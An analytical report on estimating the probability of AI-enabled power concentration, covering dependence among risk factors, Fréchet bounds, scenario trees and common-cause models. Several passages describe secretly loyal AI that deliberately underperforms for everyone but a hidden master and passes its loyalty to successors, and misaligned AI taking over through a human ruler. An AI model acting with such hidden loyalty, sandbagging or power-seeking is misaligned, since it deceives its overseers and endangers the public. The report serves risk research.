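# Modeling dependence among AI risk factors with scenario trees, Bayesian networks and copulas

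## Power concentration risk factors and the probability that they occur together

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when a small group uses AI to gain control over a state or the world, and nobody else can effectively check the group's power. There are no past cases to count, so analysts commonly estimate its probability by splitting the outcome into risk factors (events or conditions that make it more likely), judging the probability of each separately and multiplying. This works if the factors are independent, but the factors behind power concentration probably aren't. For example, a war that rushes military robots into service also leaves less time to inspect them. The final probability can change more than tenfold depending on how strong an analyst assumes such links are. Analysts can make the links explicit with scenario trees and Bayesian networks, which use diagrams and probabilities,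 or with copulas, which use a mathematical function.

### Three risk factors for a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They are writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond any AI that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

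One risk factor is an AI workforce with "singular" loyalty, which obeys one leader. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI that obeys the leader replaces enough of them, he no longer faces such refusals. This could begin without a plot, because a head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly argue that robots should follow his orders, and the designers may never settle what a robot should do when an order is illegal.

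An AI system might also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else. Forethought considers executives at a leading AI company the most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most of the research there, few employees would be in a position to notice. Each secretly loyal generation of AI could then build the next with the same loyalty, until its successors run military equipment.

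The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful AI. Training costs keep rising, AI may speed up its own development, and governments may merge rival projects for security reasons, all of which would leave fewer organisations at the frontier. Within those organisations, a chief executive or an official might restrict the best capabilities to a small group. Exclusive access is dangerous even if the army has no AI, because the people who have it could design new weapons or plan a political takeover with help that their opponents lack.

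*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to concentrated power: power grabs such as coups, wealth so large that its owners can bypass governments, and a loss of the public's ability to understand events and act together. She reports that experts disagree about which matters most, and she worries most about the combination. She also uses a stricter definition than the one above, counting power as concentrated only when a few people make all the important decisions about the future. Under her definition, a coup in one country is a step towards power concentration, while under the wider one it already counts if nobody can check the new rulers.

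### Published estimates

Published probabilities for this outcome are few and rough. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was "10% or something". He put the risk from existing political trends without AI at perhaps 2%. Asked about the next five years, he found the question really tough and gave no number.

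A month later, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), he again said 10% for the United States, "but it's very made up". This time neither he nor the host named a period. The second figure does not confirm the first, since both come from the same person and only the first has a time horizon.

Davidson's reasoning on AXRP is more useful than his 10% estimate. He thought some preconditions fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. He was less sure that a company leader would ever do something really egregious, or that the scheme would then work technically. He suggested 40% for each of two such steps, which multiplies to 16%, close enough to 10% for his purposes. He then added that a coup could come from a company or from the executive branch, so perhaps he should sum the probabilities of the two routes, which would make the total higher.

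Multiplying and adding probabilities both involve assumptions about dependence. Multiplying 40% by 40% is right if the second figure is the chance of technical success given that someone has tried. If it is an overall chance, the product could be too low, because leaders are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. Adding is right only if the two routes can never both happen. For two routes with an invented probability of 10% each, the chance of at least one is 20% if they exclude each other, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they always occur together. A tendency to occur together therefore lowers the probability that at least one item on a list happens and raises the probability that all of them do.

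Larger surveys have not filled the gap. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, so they are not a neutral sample. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. That question combines takeovers by people with takeovers by AI, yet 73% of respondents wanted more resources for work on AI-enabled human takeover.

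### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

To illustrate the vocabulary, let A be the event that one actor gains a large lead in AI, and B the event that AI loyal to one leader fills key state posts. All numbers below are invented.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability whatever happens with the others. Say it is 20% for A and 20% for B. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B once we know that A has occurred. A large lead makes loyal AI easier to install, so let P(B|A) be 50%. The joint probability is the probability that both occur, and it follows by multiplication:

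P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%.

These numbers also imply that B has a 12.5% chance of occurring when A does not. B has a 20% chance of occurring overall and a 10% chance of occurring together with A, which leaves a 10% chance that it occurs without A. The 12.5% is that 10% divided by the 80% chance that A does not occur.

A and B are independent if learning that A occurred does not change the probability of B, so P(B|A) = P(B). Their joint probability is then 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. If learning that A occurred does change the probability of B, the events are dependent, positively if B becomes more likely and negatively if it becomes less likely. Here positive dependence raises the joint probability from 4% to 10%, while both marginal probabilities stay at 20%.

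Correlation expresses the strength of the link as a single number. For yes-or-no events, score each as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not, and compute the ordinary correlation coefficient, which reduces to

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))].

With the numbers above, φ is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375. It would be 0 if the two events were independent, 1 if they always occurred together, and only −0.25 if they never did, because two events at 20% each would rarely coincide even if they were independent. A correlation that looks modest can go with a large change in the joint probability. Here, the two events coincide two and a half times as often as independence would predict.

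### Why risk factors occur together, or don't

A common cause is a condition that changes the probability of several risk factors at once. War is an obvious candidate. Forethought points out that the threat of war could push armies to deploy AI before vetting it properly, and that heads of state might use emergency powers to install AI systems with little oversight from other branches of government. Loyal AI in the army and weak oversight would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

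Fast AI progress is another such factor. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts of several harms under different speeds of progress. The median expert gives a 1% probability that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Without assuming any particular speed of progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay roughly level through 2040. Given rapid progress, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in that group turn authoritarian. The forecasts for both mass deaths and democracy are therefore worse given rapid progress.

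One factor can cause another. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can order it to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems. A head of state with exclusive access to a superb AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal AI into the army. Secret loyalties can also create exclusive access, since a secretly loyal system could do its best work for its hidden master and underperform for everyone else. Forethought concludes from these interactions that the risk of a coup is higher than if the factors were independent. Its argument for this is good, but the report does not estimate how much higher the risk is.

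People also react to danger, and their reaction can offset the factor that prompted it. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that by the time secret loyalties become feasible, the world may have recognized the danger and put checks in place. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters similarly expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe on the scale in question. If a company's alarming lead prompts legislators to tighten supervision, a large lead and failed oversight become negatively dependent, and multiplying their marginal probabilities overstates the chance that both occur.

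A commenter on the coup report's announcement on the forum LessWrong raised a harder case of negative dependence. The commenter argued that a human takeover would pre-empt an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI seizes power for itself, by ending the race that makes AI takeover likely. On that view, preventing coups might do harm. Finnveden partly agreed, writing that the remaining risk of AI takeover "would be much lower" after an AI-enabled coup. The race inside that country would be over, and there would be new evidence about alignment, since an AI capable of taking over a country had handed the power to the person who gave the orders.

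Another participant objected that the international race would probably go on, and that a misaligned AI that found it convenient to take one country through a human leader might keep him in place while it gathered more power. The participant added that a world that had let a coup happen had probably neglected basic alignment work too. This last objection describes a common cause, which pushes the dependence back towards positive. Finnveden conceded that his argument fails if the international race is very tight. He also noted that the dispute was partly about definitions. Suppose the new dictator believes he is in charge, but the AI is practically certain to end up on top. If this counts as an AI takeover, then a "human takeover" does make a later AI takeover less likely, but if it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover may well follow.

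He also comments that a person attempting a coup has to trust AI with a great deal of power and can't easily use other humans to control it. The attempt therefore makes things easy for misaligned AI, even if success would be reassuring. Because the sign of the dependence can differ between attempted and successful coups, I would not assign one to "coups and AI takeover" in general based on this exchange alone.

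The last source of dependence is shared uncertainty about how the world works. In the AXRP interview, Davidson proposed that two AI companies train their systems separately and audit each other's for secret loyalties. Separate training supports treating secret loyalties in the two systems as nearly independent, since finding that one system was secretly loyal would be no strong reason to suspect the other. But nobody yet knows how hard a well-made secret loyalty will be to detect, and that difficulty affects both audits.

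Suppose detection of a secret loyalty is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of two audits misses the loyalty 10% of the time if detection is easy and 90% of the time if it is hard. Each audit then has a 50% chance of missing it overall, so treating the audits as independent would give a 25% chance that both miss. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. The dependence comes entirely from the forecaster not knowing how hard detection is, since no event links the audits and neither influences the other. It would vanish if someone established how hard detection is.

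### The four-factor example

To compare the tools on equal terms, it helps to run one small case through all of them. The case is invented, as are its probabilities. It concerns a single country over the ten years from 2027 through 2036, and it has four risk factors:

- A: one actor gains a large AI lead, with systems clearly ahead of every rival's for at least a year.
- B: AI loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, fills key posts in the army, the police or the civil service.
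- C: oversight fails, in that courts, legislators and regulators leave a serious abuse of AI by a powerful person unchecked for at least a year.
- D: someone attempts to seize power over the state by illegal means.

A and B correspond loosely to the risk factors in the coup report, with open and secret loyalty merged into one. C and D add the failure of the safeguards and the decision to act. Each factor has a marginal probability of 20% over the whole period. If the four are independent, the probability that all of them occur is

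0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

That is one chance in 625. Independence also fixes the probability of every other count:

| Number of factors that occur | Probability if independent |
|---|---|
| None | 40.96% |
| One | 40.96% |
| Two | 15.36% |
| Three | 2.56% |
| All four | 0.16% |

On average, 0.8 factors occur regardless of the dependence between them, because the average depends only on the four marginal probabilities. Dependence changes the spread around that average. Strong positive dependence makes it more likely that none of the factors occur, much more likely that all four do, and less likely that only some do.

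The 0.16% is a tail probability, the chance of the rare extreme in which all four factors occur together. It is not the probability of power concentration itself, because an attempt to seize power could fail with all four factors present or succeed with only two or three. The figure also assumes that the factors are independent, which the links described above make doubtful. The rest of this report tests how much the figure changes without that assumption.

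## What single and pairwise probabilities leave undetermined

If four factors each have a marginal probability of 20% and are not assumed to be independent, the probability that all four occur can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Assuming independence and multiplying the marginals gives 0.16%, which is near the bottom of that range. The maximum is 125 times higher. The probability that at least one factor occurs is 59% under independence, but without that assumption it can be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

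### The Fréchet bounds

George Boole worked on limits of this kind in 1854, and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that marginal probabilities alone permit nothing tighter. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the proof in a few lines. For n events with marginal probabilities a₁ to aₙ, the Fréchet bounds are

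max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

max(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, a₁ + … + aₙ).

The probability that all the factors occur can't exceed the probability of the rarest one, because the rarest one occurs whenever they all do. The lowest possible value is 100% minus the sum of the factors' chances of not occurring, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. Each of the four factors has an 80% chance of not occurring, so the sum is 320% and the minimum is zero. For four events with a 90% probability each, the sum is only 40%, so all four must occur together at least 60% of the time.

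The probability that at least one factor occurs can be no lower than the probability of the most likely factor, here 20%, and no higher than the sum of all four probabilities, 80%. It reaches the lower limit if a single hidden cause produces all four factors in 20% of cases and none of them occurs otherwise. The probability that all four occur is then also 20%. It reaches the upper limit if no two factors can occur together, in which case the probability that all four occur is zero.

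### Joint requirements and alternative routes

As with the two coup routes earlier, dependence tends to push these two probabilities in opposite directions. For two events the trade-off is exact, because

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When the marginal probabilities of two events are fixed, each percentage point added to the probability that both occur lowers the probability that at least one occurs by one point. In the earlier example of a large AI lead and loyal AI in state posts, dependence raised the probability of both by six points, which lowered the probability of at least one from 36% to 30%.

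Positive dependence can raise or lower the final risk, depending on how the factors combine. If a takeover requires all of a large lead, loyal AI, failed oversight and an attempt, positive dependence between them usually raises the risk. If any one of several routes would be enough, positive dependence between the routes usually lowers it. Many estimates contain both structures, as Davidson's does with its steps and its two routes. Positive dependence between the steps would raise his total, while positive dependence between the routes would lower it, so an analyst who assumes independence throughout can't know in advance whether the total is too high or too low.

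The trade-off is exact only for two events. With four events, every pair can be positively dependent even when the probability that all four occur is zero.

### Two extremes with identical pairs

Suppose an analyst also assigns every pair of factors a joint probability of 8%, again an invented number. That is twice the 4% that independence implies, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Knowing only that one factor has occurred, the analyst would give any other factor a 40% chance of occurring. Four factors make six pairs, so the analyst has now supplied ten probabilities, but the chance that all four factors occur can still be anything from 0 to 8%.

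| What occurs | Highest chance of all four | Lowest chance of all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 52% |
| Exactly one | 48% (12% for each factor) | 32% (8% for each factor) |
| Exactly two | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly three | 0% | 16% (4% for each set of three) |
| All four | 8% | 0% |

The probability that all four factors occur together is at most 8%, since all four can't occur together more often than A and B do. It reaches 8% if each factor occurs either alone (12% of the time) or with all three others (8% of the time). Each factor then has a probability of 20%, and every pair has a joint probability of 8%.

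In the lowest case, factors coincide only in threes, and each of the four possible sets of three has a 4% probability. A and B both belong to two of those sets, A-B-C and A-B-D, so their joint probability is 8%. Each factor belongs to three sets, so it has a 12% chance of occurring with two others, and the remaining 8% is its chance of occurring alone. Mixing the two cases can give all four factors any joint probability in between. An equal mix, for example, gives 4%.

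The lowest case requires that whenever any three factors occur, they prevent the fourth. This is conceivable for some sets of three. For example, a leader with a large AI lead, loyal AI in the army and no working oversight may have no need to seize power illegally. It is much harder to believe for all four sets at once. But the pairwise judgments do not rule it out, so an analyst who rejects the lowest case is relying on a further belief about how three or four factors interact.

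The case with the lowest probability of all four factors occurring has a higher probability of three or more occurring, 16% against 8% in the other case. If three factors are enough for a takeover, it is the more dangerous case.

Four factors can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent. If each factor has a probability of 20%, independence implies a probability of 4% for each pair. With those same pair probabilities, all four factors can still occur together 4% of the time, provided each occurs alone 16% of the time and none occurs 32% of the time. That is 25 times the 0.16% obtained by multiplying the four single probabilities. Finding zero correlation in all six pairs therefore does not justify multiplying.

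Lenders face the same problem when they know each borrower's default probability and the correlation between any two defaults, but need the probability of many defaults at once. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, study the symmetric version, in which all borrowers are alike. They prove that every possible distribution of the number of defaults is a mixture of extreme distributions, each of which puts probability on at most three different counts. Finding the worst case is therefore manageable even for large portfolios, because only the extreme distributions need to be checked. Both cases in the table are extreme distributions, one with counts of 0, 1 and 4 and the other with counts of 0, 1 and 3. Choosing one distribution from inside the range requires an additional assumption, such as the common cause in the Bayesian network below, which yields 2.6% from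 the same pairwise probabilities.

### Finding the bounds by linear programming

Real judgments are rarely this symmetric, and working out the extremes by hand soon becomes impractical. A computer can find them using linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities.

Boros and Lee (2021) describe the linear programming formulation, which they credit to Hailperin, in *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions*. Four factors that can each occur or not have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the probability of each combination is an unknown. The 16 unknowns can't be negative and must sum to 1. Each judgment adds an equation. For instance, "A has a probability of 20%" means that the probabilities of the eight combinations containing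 A sum to 0.20. Maximising and minimising the probability that all four factors occur gives its upper and lower bounds. Boros and Lee apply the program to the probability that at least one event occurs, while *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) uses it for tail probabilities.

The four marginal probabilities, the six pairwise probabilities and the requirement that the 16 unknown probabilities sum to 1 give only 11 equations. The five missing pieces of information are the joint probabilities of the four sets of three factors and of all four together.

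Conditional judgments can also be written as linear constraints. For example, "C is at least 50% likely given A and B" becomes P(A and B and C) ≥ 0.5 × P(A and B). If the judgments contradict each other, the program has no solution. For instance, three factors with a probability of 60% each can't have a joint probability of 20% for every pair, although any single pair could.

The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so ten factors have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Researchers have developed smaller but less precise programs that group the combinations. In tests by Boros and Lee with 18 events, an improved version of one such program overshot the tightest upper bound on the probability of at least one event by 13.7% on average, and fell below the tightest lower bound by 1.8%.

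### The case for reporting a range

Probability bounds analysis makes this a general practice. Analysts calculate with what they know, assume nothing about the rest, and report the resulting range. The inputs may also be ranges. Ferson and colleagues argue that analysts should start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the range only as evidence or theory justifies, instead of starting from independence and looking for reasons to depart from it, as they usually do.

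I find this persuasive for AI risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, most current models assume independence, rarely with good reason. Replacing that assumption takes a lot of work, since even ten parameters form 45 pairs, and the report warns that modeling the links can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Bounds avoid part of this difficulty because they don't require a number for a pair whose dependence nobody can judge.

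A range can also be wide mainly because the inputs themselves are uncertain, rather than because their dependence is unknown. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) works through a decision about how many imported animals to test for disease. If the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak are assumed to be independent of the test's accuracy, the probability of a loss above 3 million lies between 0 and 47.5%. Dropping that assumption raises the upper end to 52.5%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the infection rate and the outbreak cost.

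A range such as 0 to 20% can seem too wide to guide any decision. Ferson and colleagues concede that bounds can widen quickly as the number of events grows, but they argue that anyone who wants a narrower range than the inputs allow has to supply more evidence. That is fair, but it does not help someone who has to decide now.

Wide probability ranges can sometimes still be useful for policy. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists for probability intervals on five major changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the researchers derived a probability of at least 16% that medium warming would trigger one or more of the changes, and at least 56% for high warming. The probability of at least one change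 can't be lower than that of the most likely change, so a single likely event is enough to give a useful lower bound. But when several improbable events must all occur, the Fréchet lower bound on their joint probability is zero.

A decision rule can also use the range directly. Iskandar mentions choosing the option with the best worst case. But if the upper bound on the probability of a disaster were 20%, that rule would justify almost any precaution, so narrowing the range is still useful.

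Some judgments about dependence narrow the range of possible probabilities far more than others. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a pressure tank that ruptures if the tank itself fails, a certain relay fails, or a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. Assuming independence puts the probability of rupture at 3.5 in 100,000 per use. With no assumption about dependence, the range is 3 to 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the link between the switch and the three parts, the only place where failures have to coincide. Settling most of the other links but not this one leaves the range at 3.5 to 13.5 in 100,000. Also specifying a weak correlation between the switch and the three parts narrows it to between 3.499 and 3.504.

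The same kind of comparison works for the four-factor example. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) treats it as a form of sensitivity analysis. Each row below keeps the judgments above it and adds another. All the judgments are invented.

| Judgment added | All four occur | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has a probability of 20% | 0–20% | 20–80% |
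| A and B have a joint probability of 8% | 0–8% | 32–72% |
| So does each of the other five pairs | 0–8% | 37.3–56% |
| C is 50% likely given A and B | 0–4% | 40–50% |
| D is 50–75% likely given A, B and C | 2–3% | 40–49.5% |

One pairwise probability lowers the upper bound on the probability that all four factors occur from 20% to 8%, and the other five do not lower it further. Those five are worth estimating if any one factor is enough to produce the outcome, because they halve the range for the probability that at least one occurs. If the outcome requires all the factors together, effort is better spent estimating how likely the remaining factors are once two or three are present.

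Knowing only that the dependence is positive helps much less. If each factor is at least as likely once the earlier ones have occurred as it is overall, the lower bound on the probability of all four rises from zero to 0.16%, and the upper bound stays at 20%. A stronger assumption of the same kind helps more. If each of the six pairs has a probability of 8% and the fourth factor is at least 50% likely whichever three have occurred, the probability of all four lies between 0.8% and 8%. The upper bound is still ten times the lower, but this range is enough to justify a safeguard that is worth its cost whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%.

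The 2–3% in the last row is the probability of A, times that of B given A, times that of C given A and B, times that of D given A, B and C: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 × (0.50 to 0.75). An analyst who can estimate those four probabilities can calculate the chance that all four factors occur without the remaining pairs in the table.

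## Scenario trees

A scenario tree is a branching diagram in which each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it. Multiplying the probability of A by the conditional probabilities of B, C and D, as above, gives the probability of one path through the tree. A complete tree contains every combination of the factors, so it also covers takeovers that need only some of them.

### Building the tree

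To build a scenario tree, an analyst puts the factors in some order, say A, B, C, D. The tree first splits into two branches, one on which A occurs and one on which it does not. Both branches then split on B, and so on through the remaining factors. At each split, the analyst estimates the probability of the next factor given everything that has happened on the path so far. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that exact combination. Adding the probabilities of the paths that end in the outcome gives the probability of the outcome.

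The multiplication relies on the chain rule:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

The chain rule holds exactly, whatever the dependence among the factors. For two factors, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). To add C, we treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again, which gives P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). The same step adds D. If the factors are independent, the joint probability is the product of their marginal probabilities.

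In the four-factor example, A is a large AI lead, B is loyal AI in key state posts, C is failed oversight and D is an attempt to seize power. Suppose A has a probability of 20%, B has 40% given A, C has 55% given A and B, and D has 59% given the other three. All four numbers are invented, and the last two replace the 50% and the 50–75% used earlier. The probability that all four factors occur is then

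0.20 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.59 = 0.026, or 2.6%,

about 16 times the 0.16% that independence gives.

B, C and D each still have a marginal probability of 20%, because lower probabilities on the branches where earlier factors do not occur offset the higher ones on the branches where they do. In this example, the probability on a branch depends only on how many earlier factors have occurred, so a small table can hold the whole tree.

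| Next factor | No earlier factor occurred | One did | Two did | Three did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | – | – | – |
| B | 15% | 40% | – | – |
| C | 12.4% | 30% | 55% | – |
| D | 11.1% | 21.4% | 50% | 59.1% |

For B, the two branches give 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20. The same sum over more branches gives 20% each for C and D.

If a takeover requires at least three of the four factors, five paths lead to it. The path with all four factors has a probability of 2.6%, and each of the four paths with exactly one factor missing has a probability of 1.8%, so the total is 9.8%. If the factors were independent, the total would be 2.7%. Dependence therefore multiplies this risk by less than four, compared with 16 when a takeover requires all four factors.

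### Marginal probabilities on later branches

The most common mistake is to put marginal probabilities on the later branches. An analyst might ask four specialists about one factor each, get 20% from each of them, and write 20% at every split. The tree would look like any other, but it would treat the factors as independent and give a 0.16% probability that all four occur.

A milder version of this error takes account of only one earlier factor. In the example, each factor has a 40% chance of occurring given any one of the others, so the analyst might assign 40% to each of B, C and D. That gives 0.20 × 0.40³, or 1.3%, which is half the correct answer. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that a large lead and loyal AI together make failed oversight more likely than either does alone.

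Analysts can also make the opposite error of raising the probabilities on some branches without lowering them on others. If B has a 40% chance when A occurs and keeps its 20% chance when A does not, its overall probability rises from 20% to 24%. Analysts can catch the error by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that contain B and comparing the total with B's original marginal probability. They then have to revise either the marginal or one of the conditional judgments, but the arithmetic doesn't show which was wrong.

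### The order of the questions

Four factors can go in a tree in 24 orders, and consistent judgments give the same joint probability in all of them. For example, suppose the probability of a large lead is 20%, the probability of an attempt to seize power is 10%, and the probability of an attempt given a large lead is 30%. The probability of both is then 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. If the tree starts with the attempt instead, the analyst needs the probability of a large lead given an attempt, which must be 60% because 0.10 × 0.60 is also 6%.

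However, the 30% and the 60% are probabilities of different things. To estimate how likely an attempt is given a large lead, a forecaster can imagine the situation and consider what the people in it would do. To estimate how likely a large lead is given an attempt, the forecaster has to survey all the ways an attempt could come about, including old-fashioned military coups, and judge what share of them would involve a large lead. Most people would probably find that harder. In practice, a good order is one that gives forecasters questions they can answer.

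The questions do not have to follow the order of events. Each factor in the example either occurs at some point between 2027 and 2036 or does not, so "B given A" includes cases in which loyal AI fills the key posts first and then helps its owner gain the lead. A forecaster who considers only cases in which the lead comes first will tend to give too low a probability.

### Size, pruning and hidden causes

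A tree with n yes-or-no factors has 2ⁿ paths and requires 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, or 15 for four factors and 511 for nine. A single path requires only n, so estimating the chance that every factor occurs takes little work, but filling in the complete tree soon becomes impractical as n grows.

Analysts keep trees manageable by pruning them. If a takeover needs at least three of the four factors, they can end a path once three have occurred, or once two have failed to occur, since a takeover is then impossible. This leaves 10 paths instead of 16, and 9 questions instead of 15, without changing the estimated probability of a takeover.

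Cutting paths because they seem improbable is riskier. An analyst who assumed independence and dropped every path below 1% would delete the path on which all four factors occur. Under the conditional probabilities, that path has a probability of 2.6% and stays in the tree. It therefore makes sense to estimate the dependence before deciding which paths to drop.

Even a complete tree does not show why its events are dependent. In the example, B has a 40% chance if A occurs and a 15% chance if it does not. An actor with a large lead may use it to install loyal AI, or the lead itself may have no effect and fast AI progress may make both events more likely. The tree is identical in the two cases, but the consequences for policy differ. If lawmakers prevented a large lead, the probability of loyal AI would fall from 20% to 15% in the first case and stay at 20% in the second. In fact, a single common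 cause generated every number in the table, and a Bayesian network can display such a cause.

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers used such trees for nuclear reactors decades before anyone applied them to AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. None of the plants had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity, so a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, pipes and valves and the error rates of operators.

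The team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree is a scenario tree that starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and works forward through the safety systems that might respond. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes, which it connects with logic gates. An AND gate means that the failure happens only if all the causes below it happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The team used the event trees to lay out the possible accidents and the fault trees to calculate the probability that each safety system would fail. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

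According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, limited data made these calculations uncertain, and the study's summary sounded more confident than it should have. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1977 the commission set up an outside review. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the classical method requires analysts to identify in advance how a system can fail, which is much harder for AI in open-ended settings than for a reactor.

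The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, builds an event tree step by step. After a cooling pipe breaks, the reactor should shut down, emergency water should cool the core, other systems should remove radioactivity and heat from the containment building, and the building should hold. Each of these five functions can succeed or fail, which gives 32 sequences. The engineers put the functions in roughly chronological order, placing those whose failure affects other systems near the start. Shutdown comes first because cooling water might not help if the reactor kept running.

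For the next version, they left out shutdown and split emergency cooling into an initial injection of water and a later phase that recirculates it, which again gave 32 sequences. They then pruned the branches whose outcomes were already determined. If the injection fails, the core melts and the building eventually fails, so the tree doesn't need branches for recirculation or the building. If heat removal fails, recirculation and the building both eventually fail. This left 12 sequences. The pruning relies on extreme dependence, since a core melt gives the building a 100% chance of failing.

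The appendix notes that drawing events as separate branches does not make them independent. Most of the safety systems need electricity, so the engineers gave electric power its own place in the tree, where its failure forms a thirteenth sequence. Other links are harder to see. In one type of reactor, two injection systems and a spray system draw water from the same tank. An event tree with a separate branch for each system does not show this, but the tank appears in each system's fault tree, so the engineers discovered the link when they combined the fault trees.

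### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A shared tank or power supply can produce a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all of them, and that the rest occur independently.

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails with a probability of 0.001 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with a probability of 0.001², or one in a million. Now let β be 10%. Each pump's 0.001 consists of 0.0001 from shared causes and 0.0009 from its own faults, and the probability that both fail is about

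0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101,

or roughly one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the independent answer, although neither pump has become less reliable and the correlation between their failures is only 0.10.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A third pump would lower the chance of total failure to one in a billion if failures were independent, but with β at 10% the chance would stay at one in ten thousand. Halving β would halve that chance, so the money for a third pump would be better spent on giving the two existing pumps separate power supplies.

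Safeguards against a takeover could have the same weakness. If a court and an inspectorate both review evidence with AI from one company, a secret loyalty in that AI could disable both, and adding another agency that uses the same AI would help very little. Choosing β is difficult because there are no records of courts facing secretly loyal AI comparable to the records engineers have of pump failures. The model also allows only for shared causes that disable everything at once. A shared condition that merely makes each failure more likely, like the difficulty of detecting secret loyalties in the two-audit example, needs a different model.

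### Early trees for AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain of conditional probabilities about AI. It estimates the probability that an AI takeover will, by 2070, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith divides this scenario into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

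| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
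| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither number measures power concentration as defined here, because he excluded scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

His six premises form a single path and omit the other branches, so he regarded the product of their probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

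An appendix with a shorter version of the argument gives some information about one missing branch. This version drops the premise about incentives, and Carlsmith lowers the probability of the next premise from 40% to 35%, explaining that dangerous AI would look less attractive to deploy if the incentives were weak. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives, these numbers imply that the next premise has a 15% probability without them, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

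Carlsmith also worried about a subtler form of the mistake described above. People may find it hard to fully imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, so the conditional probabilities they write down may be too close to the marginal ones. Whether long chains bias estimates downward is disputed.

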